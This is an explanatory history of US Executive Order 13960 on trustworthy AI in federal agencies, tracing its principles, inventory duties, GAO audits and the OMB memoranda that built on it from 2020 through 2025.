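# How Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in US federal agencies outlasted changes of administration, 2021 to 2025

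## What the 2020 order required, and its slow start to 2022

Executive Order 13960 sets nine principles for how civilian agencies of the United States government use artificial intelligence (AI). It also requires each agency to list its uses of AI every year and to publish as much of the list as it can. President Donald Trump signed the order, titled "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", on 3 December 2020, seven weeks before his first term ended. President Joe Biden left it in place and built on it. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's own AI order, but his administration kept citing the 2020 order.

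The order's "survival" can mean that no president revoked it, that later laws and policies relied on it, or that agencies did what it requires. One of these can be true without the others. At the end of 2022 the order was fully in force, but many agencies were behind on it or had skipped parts of it.

### How an executive order ends

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. It draws on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, so it needs no vote in Congress. It stays in force until a president revokes or replaces it, until it expires by its own terms, or until a statute overrides it. (A court can also strike down an order that exceeds the president's powers.)

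A change of president does not end an executive order. The order binds agencies as an act of the office, whoever holds it, so it can continue because a successor approves of it or has not yet dealt with it. Some orders last for decades this way. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, was created by an executive order in November 1993. It was still listed among the bodies overseeing federal AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. A president can just as easily end an order by issuing another. According to GAO, Trump used Executive Order 14148 in January 2025 to rescind Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had placed more than 100 requirements on agencies and was less than fifteen months old.

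Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) has no expiry date, so it stayed in force through Biden's term without anyone having to decide to keep it. Its survival alone is weak evidence that Biden's officials thought well of it.

### The principles and who must follow them

In the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a short summary of the order, the Trump administration presented it as a way to speed up the adoption of AI and to build public trust in it. Section 1 of the order links the two, on the reasoning that adoption "will depend significantly on public trust". Under section 3, agencies must adhere to nine principles when they design, develop, acquire or use AI. Their AI must be:

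- **Lawful and respectful of the nation's values**, which includes the laws on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- **Purposeful and performance-driven**: the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
- **Accurate, reliable and effective**, and consistent with the use cases for which its developers trained it.
- **Safe, secure and resilient**, including against deliberate manipulation.
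- **Understandable** to subject experts, users and others, "as appropriate".
- **Responsible and traceable**: people have clear roles, and the agency documents design, inputs and outputs as far as practicable.
- **Regularly monitored**: the agency tests its applications against the principles and should keep a way to switch off any that stray from their intended use.
- **Transparent** to Congress and the public, within the limits of privacy and of protected law enforcement and security information.
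- **Accountable**: the agency audits its own safeguards and trains the staff responsible.

Section 3 set no accuracy level, prescribed no test and did not rank uses by risk, so an official could not tell from the text alone whether a particular chatbot or fraud detector complied. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management policy to agencies, was to supply that detail. Section 4 gave OMB 180 days, until 1 June 2021, to post a public roadmap of the guidance it meant to write or revise, with timelines and, where appropriate, a schedule for consulting the public. The order set no deadline for the guidance itself. In the meantime, OMB's existing information technology policies continued to apply to AI where they fitted.

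Within each agency, section 8 required the naming of one or more responsible officials within 30 days, to coordinate work on the principles.

The scope is broad in some directions. It takes in existing and new systems, AI embedded in other software, and AI that contractors build for an agency's mission. But sections 8 and 9 cut out a great deal:

- the Department of Defense, and agencies or components that lie wholly within the intelligence community;
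- independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission;
- AI in defense or national security systems, wherever they sit;
- AI inside common commercial products, for which the order's examples are word processors and map navigation;
- research and development, although the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government uses.

The exemption for commercial products probably seemed minor in 2020, when the AI in a word processor did little more than correct spelling. The exclusion of research caused problems almost immediately, as the first inventories showed.

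### The inventory timetable

Section 5 sets out more procedures than any other part of the order. It covers unclassified, non-sensitive AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. The right-hand column below gives the latest date for each step if everyone had used all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
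| The Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, publishes the criteria and format for inventories | 60 days from the order | 1 February 2021 |
| Each agency prepares its inventory, and does so again every year | 180 days from the council's guidance | 31 July 2021 |
| Agencies share their inventories with one another | 60 days from the inventory | 29 September 2021 |
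| Agencies publish their inventories, and their responsible officials approve plans to bring AI into line with the order or retire it | 120 days from the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| Agencies "strive to" carry out the plans, within existing resources | 180 days from approval | 27 May 2022 |

The plan to fix or retire applications gives the principles practical effect. An inventory only records what an agency has, but to write the plan, the agency must compare each application with the order and decide what to do about the ones that fall short.

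Every deadline after the CIO Council's ran from the completion of an earlier step, so no agency's inventory could be late until the council had published its guidance. The council did so in October 2021, eight months late, which moved the deadline for inventories to about April 2022 and the deadline for plans to August 2022.

People outside government could do little about such delays. Under Section 10(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its staff. A person who believes that an agency has hidden an AI system, or kept one running against the principles, cannot sue for breach of the order, though other laws may allow a challenge. The order also sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline. Enforcement depends on the president, OMB, each agency's own officials, and pressure from Congress and its auditors.

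### A separate duty in statute

On 27 December 2020, 24 days after Trump signed the order, the AI in Government Act of 2020 became law as part of a large spending package. The Act separately required OMB to release a draft memorandum for public comment within 180 days and issue the memorandum to all agencies within 270. The Act's text, in the notes to the U.S. Code, does not mention the order, its nine principles or the inventories.

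The memorandum had to inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, and recommend ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security. It also had to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency would then have 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years. The Act's definition of "agency" is also wider than the order's, since it does not exclude the Defense Department or independent regulators.

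From the end of 2020, OMB had two separate legal obligations to give agencies guidance on AI. A president could cancel the roadmap by signing an order, but it would take an act of Congress to end the requirement for the memorandum and its updates into the 2030s.

### What OMB and the agencies did

OMB met neither obligation on time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit that ran from April 2022 to December 2023, gives the fullest account. In autumn 2023, GAO sent OMB a draft recommending that it post the roadmap, which was by then more than two years overdue. OMB disagreed, answering that the deadlines in Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, "effectively provide a public roadmap". GAO accepted this and marked the requirement as implemented, which put its completion 29 months after the deadline set under Trump's order.

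OMB was also late with the memorandum required by statute. A draft was due by 25 June 2021 and the final version by 23 September 2021, but OMB did not release a draft until 1 November 2023. It had told the auditors that work was under way, without giving a completion date. This delay and the one under the order were almost the same length, which suggests that the order's lower legal rank than a statute was not the main problem.

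Outside scrutiny had started by 20 December 2022, when Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper by Lawrence, Cui and Ho on how federal AI policy was being implemented. Three days later, Congress made an inventory a statutory requirement with the Advancing American AI Act.

GAO audited 23 of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, leaving out Defense. It obtained the inventories that agencies had submitted to OMB for fiscal year 2022, including uses withheld from the public, and compared each entry with the CIO Council's template. It also graded agencies on whether they had evidence that they met the order's other requirements.

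Twenty agencies reported 1,241 use cases. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the exempt Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported none. NASA (390) and the Department of Commerce (285) accounted for more than half. Only 228 uses were definitely in operation, while 516 were still plans and 346 had no stage recorded. Agencies had cleared 888 for publication. The other 353 included uses that GAO counted as undisclosed only because agencies hadn't answered whether they could be published.

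Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The other five, from the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Justice and Education departments and the Office of Personnel Management, held only 19 use cases between them, so about 98% of the government's reported uses were in flawed inventories. Thirteen agencies left out required details such as the responsible office or a contact. Nine listed a total of 277 research projects that the order excludes, more than a fifth of all reported uses. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The checks compared entries with a template, so they could find blank fields but not systems that nobody had entered.

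Some of the problems came from the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave "FDA approved" as a stage of development. Its officials said that none of the template's options fitted and that there was no "other" option. VA also noted that the CIO Council's guidance allowed research uses in some cases, such as a project that had produced a research paper, even though the order excludes research. GAO accepted this and corrected its report. Other agencies blamed staff mistakes, and State said it had listed research projects because it expected them to move into use.

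Compliance varied widely across the order's requirements. The table shows compliance as of September 2023, and the counts at the end of 2022 were almost certainly no higher.

| Duty in the order | Agencies that had met it |
|---|---|
| Name a responsible official | 23 of 23 |
| Prepare an inventory | 20 of the 20 with uses to report |
| Publish the inventory | 18 of 20; the other two said they had nothing to publish |
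| Plan to fix or retire uses that conflict with the order | 10 of 20, with 2 more in part |

Even the rows that show high compliance need some caution. The U.S. Agency for International Development was one of the two agencies with nothing to publish, yet its submission to OMB had marked 30 of its 37 uses as fit for release. The large drop in compliance was on the plan, the only duty that required agencies to judge their own systems. The ten agencies with a complete plan had 342 of the 1,241 use cases, or 28%. NASA's plan had no steps for dealing with applications that failed, and Commerce had no plan.

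The eight agencies without any plan gave different reasons. Commerce and the Department of the Interior said that all their uses already complied. That reading has some basis, since section 5 refers to plans to "achieve consistency", and an agency whose uses already complied might think it didn't need a plan. GAO did not accept it, and both departments then agreed to produce a plan. Education, Treasury, Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management said, a year after the due date, that work was planned or in progress. Homeland Security had issued a policy statement on AI that contained no such plan. The General Services Administration was waiting for a new executive order and OMB memorandum.

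That last answer shows most clearly how an order can stay in force without being followed. The principles depended on OMB for their detail, and an agency that expected new rules at any moment had little reason to measure its systems against the old ones. GAO concluded that the lack of guidance had contributed to agencies' failures. But it doesn't fully explain them, because ten agencies wrote their plans under the same conditions.

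The order also set some smaller requirements. It gave the Office of Personnel Management 45 days to list the government's staff rotation programs, to help spread AI expertise. By its own account, the office did so only after asking agencies for the information in June 2023. The General Services Administration had 90 days to create an AI track in a fellowship program for outside technologists. It met the requirement because it had already set one up in March 2020, nine months before Trump signed the order.

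In its 2023 audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, most of them about inventories and plans under the order. GAO found that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

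## Congress and the Biden administration build on the order, 2022 to 2024

Only an executive order required the inventories until 23 December 2022, when the Advancing American AI Act became law as part of the annual defense authorization act (Public Law 117-263). After that, a president could not end them early without Congress. Congress codified, or wrote into statute, only part of what the 2020 order required, and it put a time limit on that part.

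### What the Act kept and what it left out

The *Advancing American AI Act* (2022), which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, covers inventories in section 7225. The table compares that section with section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) and the parts of the order that set its scope.

| Subject | 2020 order | Section 7225 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The CIO Council | OMB's director, after consulting the CIO Council and others |
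| Keeping an inventory of current and planned uses | Every year | "Continuously", with no set interval |
| Sharing it with other agencies | By a fixed deadline | No deadline |
| Publishing it | By a fixed deadline | No deadline, and in a manner OMB's director chooses |
| Checking existing AI against the order | Required | Absent |
| Planning to fix or retire AI that conflicts with the order | Required | Absent |
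| A central public directory of uses | Absent | OMB "is encouraged" to arrange one |
| Independent regulators | Excluded | Included |
| Department of Defense | Excluded | Excluded |
| End date | None | After five years |

Unlike the order, which binds agencies directly, the Act requires OMB's director to make agencies keep inventories. Under the Act, an agency need not act until OMB instructs it to. OMB also has a lot of freedom over what to ask for, so a director could satisfy section 7225 by requiring much less than the order does.

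The Act covers more agencies than the order because it uses the general definition of "agency" in federal information law, which includes independent regulators. It is less clear about which AI counts. The order excludes research, but Section 7225 doesn't mention it. Both the order and the Act exclude common commercial products, but the Act excludes them only from its definition of an "artificial intelligence system". Section 7225 instead refers to "use cases", which the Act doesn't define. OMB later had to decide whether research and common commercial products counted.

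The Act's largest omission was the duty to fix or retire AI that breaks the nine principles. In an audit a year after the Act, GAO found that this was also the duty agencies had most often failed to carry out. Because the duty still rested on the order alone, any president could cancel it without Congress.

Section 7224(a) names the 2020 order, but only requires OMB's director to "consider" its principles when writing the memorandum that the AI in Government Act of 2020 already required. The director must also consider an April 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the views of academics, industry and civil liberties experts. A director could consider all nine principles, depart from every one, and still comply. But because the statute refers to the principles "articulated in" the order, OMB would probably have to consider them even if a president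 revoked the order.

### When the statutory duty ends

Under Section 7225, OMB's director must impose the requirement within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years", but the section gives no calendar date for its expiry. Sixty days after enactment on 23 December 2022 was 21 February 2023, and five years from then is 21 February 2028. GAO gives the starting deadline as 23 February 2023, apparently counting two months instead of 60 days, which would move the end to 23 February 2028.

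OMB had up to sixty days to impose the requirement, so the five years might instead run from the day it actually did so. They might also run from enactment, which would end the duty on 23 December 2027. That second reading is less likely because Congress used different wording when it set a fixed end date in section 7224(d), on AI contracts, which "shall cease to be effective" five years after enactment. February 2028 is the better reading, but the text leaves room for doubt.

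The difference may not matter for a yearly inventory. OMB set the 2024 deadline in mid-December, and an inventory due in mid-December 2027 would fall within the five years under any of these readings. If that inventory slipped into January 2028, whether it still fell within the five years would be open to argument.

Later bills have proposed extending the statutory duty beyond that point. If Congress does not extend it, the agencies covered by the 2020 order would still have to complete an inventory each year. GAO's list of requirements in force in July 2025 shows the order's inventory as annual, with no end date. The order has never covered independent regulators, so they could stop when the statute lapses unless OMB found another legal basis for including them.

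### Two references in Biden's order

The Act did nothing to speed up the guidance that OMB was already required to issue, and OMB still had not issued it when Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Most of that order's subjects, from workers' rights to privacy research, were outside the scope of the 2020 order. Section 10.1 covers the government's own use of AI and refers to the 2020 order twice.

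The first reference is in section 10.1(b)(i) of Biden's order, which directed OMB to require every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, a new post with primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risk. The officer was also to carry out "the responsibilities described in section 8(c)" of the 2020 order, under which each agency had named an official to coordinate work on the nine principles. The Chief AI Officer therefore took over that official's duties and gained broader ones. Under the 2020 order, the section 8 official also had to approve the plans to fix or retire AI. Biden's order doesn't mention that power, though it presumably passed to the Chief AI Officer along with the other duties.

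The second reference is in section 10.1(e), which required OMB to issue inventory instructions every year "pursuant to section 7225(a)" of the Act and, through them, to "update or replace the guidance originally established in section 5" of the 2020 order. "Guidance" here means only the criteria and formats that section 5 had required the CIO Council to write, and OMB later read it this way too. Biden's order therefore moved the job of writing the instructions from the council to OMB but did not repeal section 5. Agencies kept their own duties under that section, including the duty to fix or retire AI applications that did not comply with the 2020 order.

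Biden's order set out eight "guiding principles and priorities", and Section 10.1 doesn't mention the 2020 order's nine principles by name. Biden's order directed OMB to draw safeguards, where appropriate, from two newer documents, the White House science office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The Biden administration used the 2020 order mainly for its officials and inventories, and took the standards that AI had to meet mostly from other sources.

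Biden's order gave OMB 150 days to publish the final guidance, and OMB did so on the last day, 28 March 2024. This was two and a half years after the deadline set by the AI in Government Act. GAO later found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it selected from the order, including this one. OMB had missed both of its earlier deadlines, so it probably met the 2024 deadline more because of White House attention than legal force.

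### The memorandum and its legal footing

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the guidance as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Its opening paragraph lists the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act and Executive Order 14110 as its legal bases, but not the 2020 order.

It appears in four places further on:

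- Footnote 7 notes that the 2020 order and Biden's order both left out independent regulators, and that the memorandum covers them.
- Section 3(b)(ii) repeats that Chief AI Officers carry out the duties in section 8(c) of the 2020 order.
- Footnote 12, attached to that sentence, gives the order's title and a link.
- Section 5(c) encourages agencies to keep developing their own practices, consistent with the principles in the 2020 order and two of Biden's.

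Only the second of these carries over a duty from the 2020 order. The fourth is the memorandum's only mention of the principles, and it is an encouragement rather than a duty. Judged by citations alone, the order's influence would seem to have almost disappeared by 2024.

Footnote 7 also matters because neither president's order reached independent regulators, so OMB could bring them in only by relying on statutes. The draft that Young had published for comment in November 2023, under the same title, made a similar point and expressly tied the inventory clause to section 7225, but the final version of the clause has no citation.

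OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published reply to the 208 comments on the draft, discusses OMB's authority in more detail. One commenter doubted that any statute let OMB order agencies to stop using AI that broke the memorandum's rules. OMB cited three statutory grounds in reply and did not mention Biden's order in that passage.

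The first ground was the AI in Government Act, which requires the memorandum. Under the Act, the memorandum is to "inform" policies, "recommend" approaches and "identify" best practices. None of these obviously includes an order to switch a system off. But the Act requires each agency to publish a plan "to achieve consistency with the memorandum", which suggests that agencies are not free to ignore it.

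OMB's second ground was a clause in section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act, which lets the director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use and the protection of data. OMB quoted the clause with an ellipsis that left out words about contracts. GAO later summarized the whole requirement as one about contracts, which gives the commenter's doubt some support. This clause also expires on 23 December 2027.

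The third was OMB's older, general power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and technology. It is the broadest of the three and seems the firmest.

OMB did rely on Biden's order when commenters asked for the memorandum to cover national security systems, replying that section 10.1(i) of the order ruled this out. A new administration could revoke the order in a day, but M-24-10 had a second basis and would not automatically lapse. OMB would still have to withdraw or rewrite it, as it did in April 2025.

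### Comply by 1 December 2024, or stop

The 2020 order applied the same nine principles to every use it covered, while M-24-10 reserved its strictest rules for two categories. AI is "rights-impacting" when its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization that significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It is "safety-impacting" when its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

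An appendix made the categories easier to apply by listing 14 kinds of purpose that OMB presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting. The first list included running the safety functions of dams and power grids, and the second included identifying criminal suspects, screening tenants and choosing whom to audit. Medical diagnosis was on both. A Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, but only after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

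Both categories had to meet nine minimum practices. Before using the AI, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the project review the results. While the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it, reassess its risks at least once a year, reduce new risks, train its operators, keep humans responsible for significant decisions and tell the public about it. Six more practices applied to rights-impacting AI, including checking for discrimination, notifying people of adverse decisions and offering a human alternative where practicable. Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) gave the example of opting out of facial recognition at airport security.

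Many of these practices resemble the 2020 principles in more detail. The principle that AI should be "regularly monitored" became a review at least once a year, with new testing. The principle that benefits should "significantly outweigh" risks became an instruction not to use AI whose benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" them. Officials could now check a particular system against a list, which they could not do with the 2020 text alone.

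Under M-24-10, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make their AI in the two categories follow the practices or stop using it. This was the closest the Biden administration came to enforcing the 2020 order's duty to fix or retire noncompliant AI. The 2020 order covered every application in its scope, but asked agencies only to "strive to" carry out their plans within existing resources. M-24-10's deadline was binding, but it did not apply to most low-risk AI. Unlike the 2020 order, the memo also covered the Department of Defense, except for its national security systems.

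M-24-10 let agencies ask OMB, before 15 October 2024, to extend the deadline for a particular use by up to one year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice after finding that following it would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper essential agency work. Some commenters thought this gave the officers too much discretion. OMB kept the waivers but added a yearly certification and a public summary of each one. It declined to commit in advance to budget penalties for agencies that broke the rules. The memorandum, like the 2020 order, gave the public no right to enforce it.

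M-24-10 also overlapped with the 2020 order, because it did not cancel the order's fix-or-retire duty. That duty still formally applied to AI in neither category, such as a low-stakes chatbot, and in July 2025 GAO still listed the yearly check of existing AI against the order as a requirement. But agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-24-10 by 24 September 2024, and an agency short of staff had little reason to write a second set for the older order.

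### New officers and new inventories

M-24-10 gave agencies 60 days, until 27 May 2024, to appoint their Chief AI Officers. The 2020 order had described its responsible official's job in one sentence, while M-24-10 listed 21 responsibilities for the new officers, from advising the head of the agency to keeping the inventory and making sure noncompliant AI did not stay in use. Agencies could give the title to an existing chief information or data officer who had significant expertise in AI. The large agencies also had to set up an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

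The memorandum required every agency except Defense and the intelligence community to inventory its AI uses at least once a year. The requirement restored the yearly interval that section 7225 lacks and extended it to independent regulators. From 2024, agencies had to mark which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting and explain how they were managing the risks. They also had to publish totals for uses they could not list individually, including those at Defense.

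The detailed rules came on 14 August 2024, in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). It names section 7225(a) and Biden's order as its authority, and states that it supersedes the inventory guidance issued under section 5 of the 2020 order. Several of its rules dealt with faults that GAO had found in the first inventories:

- Research stayed out, unless it was already influencing decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operation.
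- A use counted as "planned" only once an agency had committed money or staff to it, or approved a formal plan.
- Agencies had to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use.
- An agency that withheld a use had to justify it. Avoiding embarrassment was not an acceptable reason, and neither was the fact that the public never dealt with the system.

OMB also told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. It set the deadline at 16 December 2024, about two weeks after agencies had to stop using noncompliant AI and five weeks before Biden left office. An agency with a full extension had until 1 December 2025 to meet the minimum practices, more than ten months into the next president's term.

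## Biden's order is revoked and the 2020 order is kept, January to April 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which the Federal Register (2025) published eight days later. The same order revoked Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, from which M-24-10 had taken some of the Chief AI Officers' duties (items (ggg) and (bbb) respectively). It listed 78 presidential actions, all from Biden's term, and did not include the 2020 order.

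Section 3(b) of the same order gave two White House officials 45 days to propose further revocations, but only of documents "issued by the prior administration". The review therefore did not cover documents Trump had signed in his first term. It led to his next set of revocations, in March 2025, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order. Trump's letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), names it as the revoking order. Some law firms' summaries give the wrong number, and may have confused it with Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January. The first section of 14179 says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no clause in it revokes anything,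 and it refers to Biden's order as already revoked.

Section 5(a) of Executive Order 14179 required three White House advisers to review everything officials had done "pursuant to" Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so (Route Fifty, *Trump signs AI executive order*, 2025). The review did not cover the 2020 order, because it was issued almost three years before Biden's. It did cover much of what the Biden administration had built on the 2020 order, such as the Chief AI Officers and the inventory instructions of August 2024.

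Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda "as necessary": M-24-10, on using AI, and M-24-18, on buying it.

### Why M-24-10 did not lapse

M-24-10 outlived Biden's order by 73 days. Young had also based it on two statutes, which the revocation did not touch.

Trump's own orders implied that OMB memorandum M-24-10 was still in force. Executive Order 14148 directed officials to "rescind, replace, or amend" actions taken under the revoked orders, and Executive Order 14179 directed OMB to revise M-24-10. Neither instruction would have been necessary if the memorandum had already lapsed.

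The revocation weakened some of the 2020 order's clauses. From 20 January, only OMB's memorandum, no longer a presidential order, required agencies to have Chief AI Officers and give them the duties in section 8(c).

OMB's 60 days ran out on 24 March 2025. Its new director, Russell Vought, issued both replacements on 3 April, ten days late.

### Seven references in M-25-21

Vought replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. M-24-10 had mentioned the 2020 order in four places. The new memorandum does so in seven:

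- **Note 3** lists the order among four laws and policies with which the memorandum's main requirements are consistent. The others are the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act and Executive Order 14179.
- **Note 5** explains that the memorandum covers independent regulators, although the order does not.
- **Section 3(a)** tells agency heads to appoint Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards, "consistent with" the order and 14179.
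- **Section 3(b)(iii)** gives agencies 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to bring their policies on IT infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and privacy into line with the order, among other texts.
- **Section 3(c)(i)** creates a Chief AI Officer Council, partly to advance "the AI Principles established by Section 6" of the order.
- **The opening of section 4** requires agencies to ensure that their use of AI is "trustworthy, secure, and accountable, in accordance with" the order.
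- **Section 4(a)** encourages agencies to keep developing their own practices, consistent with the principles in the order and 14179.

The reference in section 3(c)(i) is wrong, because the nine principles are in section 3 of the order, not section 6. Section 6 covers coordination between agencies, which is also the council's job, so the drafters probably meant to cite it but described it incorrectly. The error has no significant legal effect, since the order has only one set of principles.

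Sections 3(b)(iii) and 4 matter most because both use "must". M-24-10 had mentioned the principles only in a sentence of encouragement, which section 4(a) repeats almost word for word. The 2024 version named the 2020 order together with Biden's AI and equity orders. Vought deleted Biden's two orders, which Trump had revoked, and added Executive Order 14179, which sets out a policy but no principles for agencies to follow. The nine principles of the 2020 order are therefore the only list of principles the sentence still refers to.

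M-25-21 otherwise relies on the 2020 order less than a count of its references would lead one to expect. M-24-10 had expressly given Chief AI Officers the duties in section 8(c) of the order, and M-25-21 drops that clause. It also leaves out the order's duty to check existing AI against the principles and then fix or retire it. For the inventory, the order's best-known requirement, note 20 cites only section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act. The statute gives the inventory a firmer basis for now, but the statutory duty ends around February 2028, while the order's does not.

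### M-24-10 and M-25-21 compared

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bases cited | Two statutes and Executive Order 14110 | The same two statutes, Executive Order 14179 and the 2020 order |
| Chief AI Officers | Required within 60 days; 21 listed responsibilities | Required within 60 days; 10 listed responsibilities |
| Inventories | At least yearly, plus public totals for uses not listed individually | At least yearly; no requirement for totals |
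| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting, with 28 presumed purposes | High-impact, with 15 presumed purposes |
| Deadline for minimum practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026, with no extensions |
| Pilots | Covered if they ran in real-world conditions | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Waivers | Written reasons, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly certification and a public summary | The same |
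| Equity provisions | Test for disparities between demographic groups; consult underserved communities | Removed, though agencies must still address unlawful discrimination |

AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This category covers most of what the two categories in M-24-10 did, but agencies can more easily exclude a listed use from it. M-24-10 allowed only the Chief AI Officer to do this, after a risk assessment, whereas M-25-21 allows "an appropriate agency official" to do it by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing. Section 4(a) requires the Chief AI Officer to show such decisions to OMB "upon request", but the table of deadlines at the end requires agencies to report them directly, so OMB would have to clarify which rule applies.

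### Buying AI under M-25-22

The second memorandum, M-25-22, governs how agencies buy AI. It replaced M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), which OMB issued four months before Biden left office. Both are based on section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act, which required OMB to develop a way to make AI contracts follow its guidance on using AI. Trump therefore could not have ended this requirement just by revoking Biden's order. Section 7224(d) expires in December 2027, shortly before the section on inventories.

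M-24-18 opens by citing the Act, Biden's order and M-24-10, and it mentions the 2020 order only in a footnote about which agencies it covers. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) cites the 2020 order in its first sentence, which describes the order as directing agencies to use "safe and secure" AI in innovative ways. It later requires purchased AI to preserve public trust in the manner the order outlines, with a footnote quoting the order's policy section.

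M-25-22 also applies the principles to purchasing. Under section 4(a)(i), the team planning a purchase "must identify potential risks" to the agency's implementation of the nine principles. M-25-21 has no such step for individual systems. Staff must now consider the principles before the agency signs a contract, when changing course is still easy. The section requires them only to identify the risks, not to reject a product that conflicts with a principle. Contracts for high-impact AI, however, must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices.

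The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals and extensions exercised after that date. They do not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, most research purchases, or common commercial products such as word processors.

M-25-22 also shows signs of hurried drafting. One footnote describes high-impact AI as AI that is "the primary basis" for a decision, but M-25-21 says "a principal basis". Because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, an official who relied on the footnote would flag fewer systems. M-25-22 presents the definition as M-25-21's, so the wording in M-25-21 should prevail.

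### How much continued

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) makes the fullest case that little changed. It notes that OMB kept the governance boards, the inventories, most of the risk practices and the Chief AI Officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024. It traces these back through Biden's policies to the 2020 order and concludes that OMB "has chosen not to dismantle that architecture but instead to reinforce it". The work agencies had put into hiring experts and cataloguing their systems would not be wasted.

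Brookings dates the memoranda 15 April, but they are dated 3 April, which makes the deadline for high-impact AI 3 April 2026. It also treats public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 already required it. The requirement is therefore an example of OMB keeping the rules rather than strengthening them.

The White House described the change as larger, saying that the memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", as quoted in a law-firm note on Mondaq. Lynne Parker of the White House science office said in the White House announcement that they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". In the same announcement, the White House promised to maintain strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

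A civil-liberties critic could object to Brookings that M-25-21 drops the earlier duties to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them and to offer an opt-out. The exception is for pilots, which people should be able to opt out of when possible. The memo keeps human review and appeals "when appropriate", but a person who doesn't know AI was involved may have no reason to ask for them.

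M-24-10 made agencies test whether a system performed worse for some groups and whether other data could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. M-25-21 dropped these tests. Civil rights law still applies, and impact assessments must cover planned measures against unlawful discrimination and, when applicable, describe any data about legally protected groups. These safeguards only partly replace the tests, because without testing an agency could easily miss an unintended disparity.

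The exemption for pilots is another possible gap, because M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. M-24-10 also encouraged pilots, but it exempted only controlled tests and the evaluation of products before purchase. M-25-21 does require a Chief AI Officer to certify each pilot and agencies to apply the minimum practices where practicable. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how many pilots an agency runs and whether it ends them.

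M-25-21 is stricter in some ways. M-24-10 required appeals and public consultation only for rights-impacting AI, while M-25-21 requires its versions of both for all high-impact AI, including systems that affect only safety. M-25-21 also offers no extensions. But it rescinded M-24-10 immediately and gave agencies a year to implement the new practices, so systems that should have complied by December 2024 got a new deadline.

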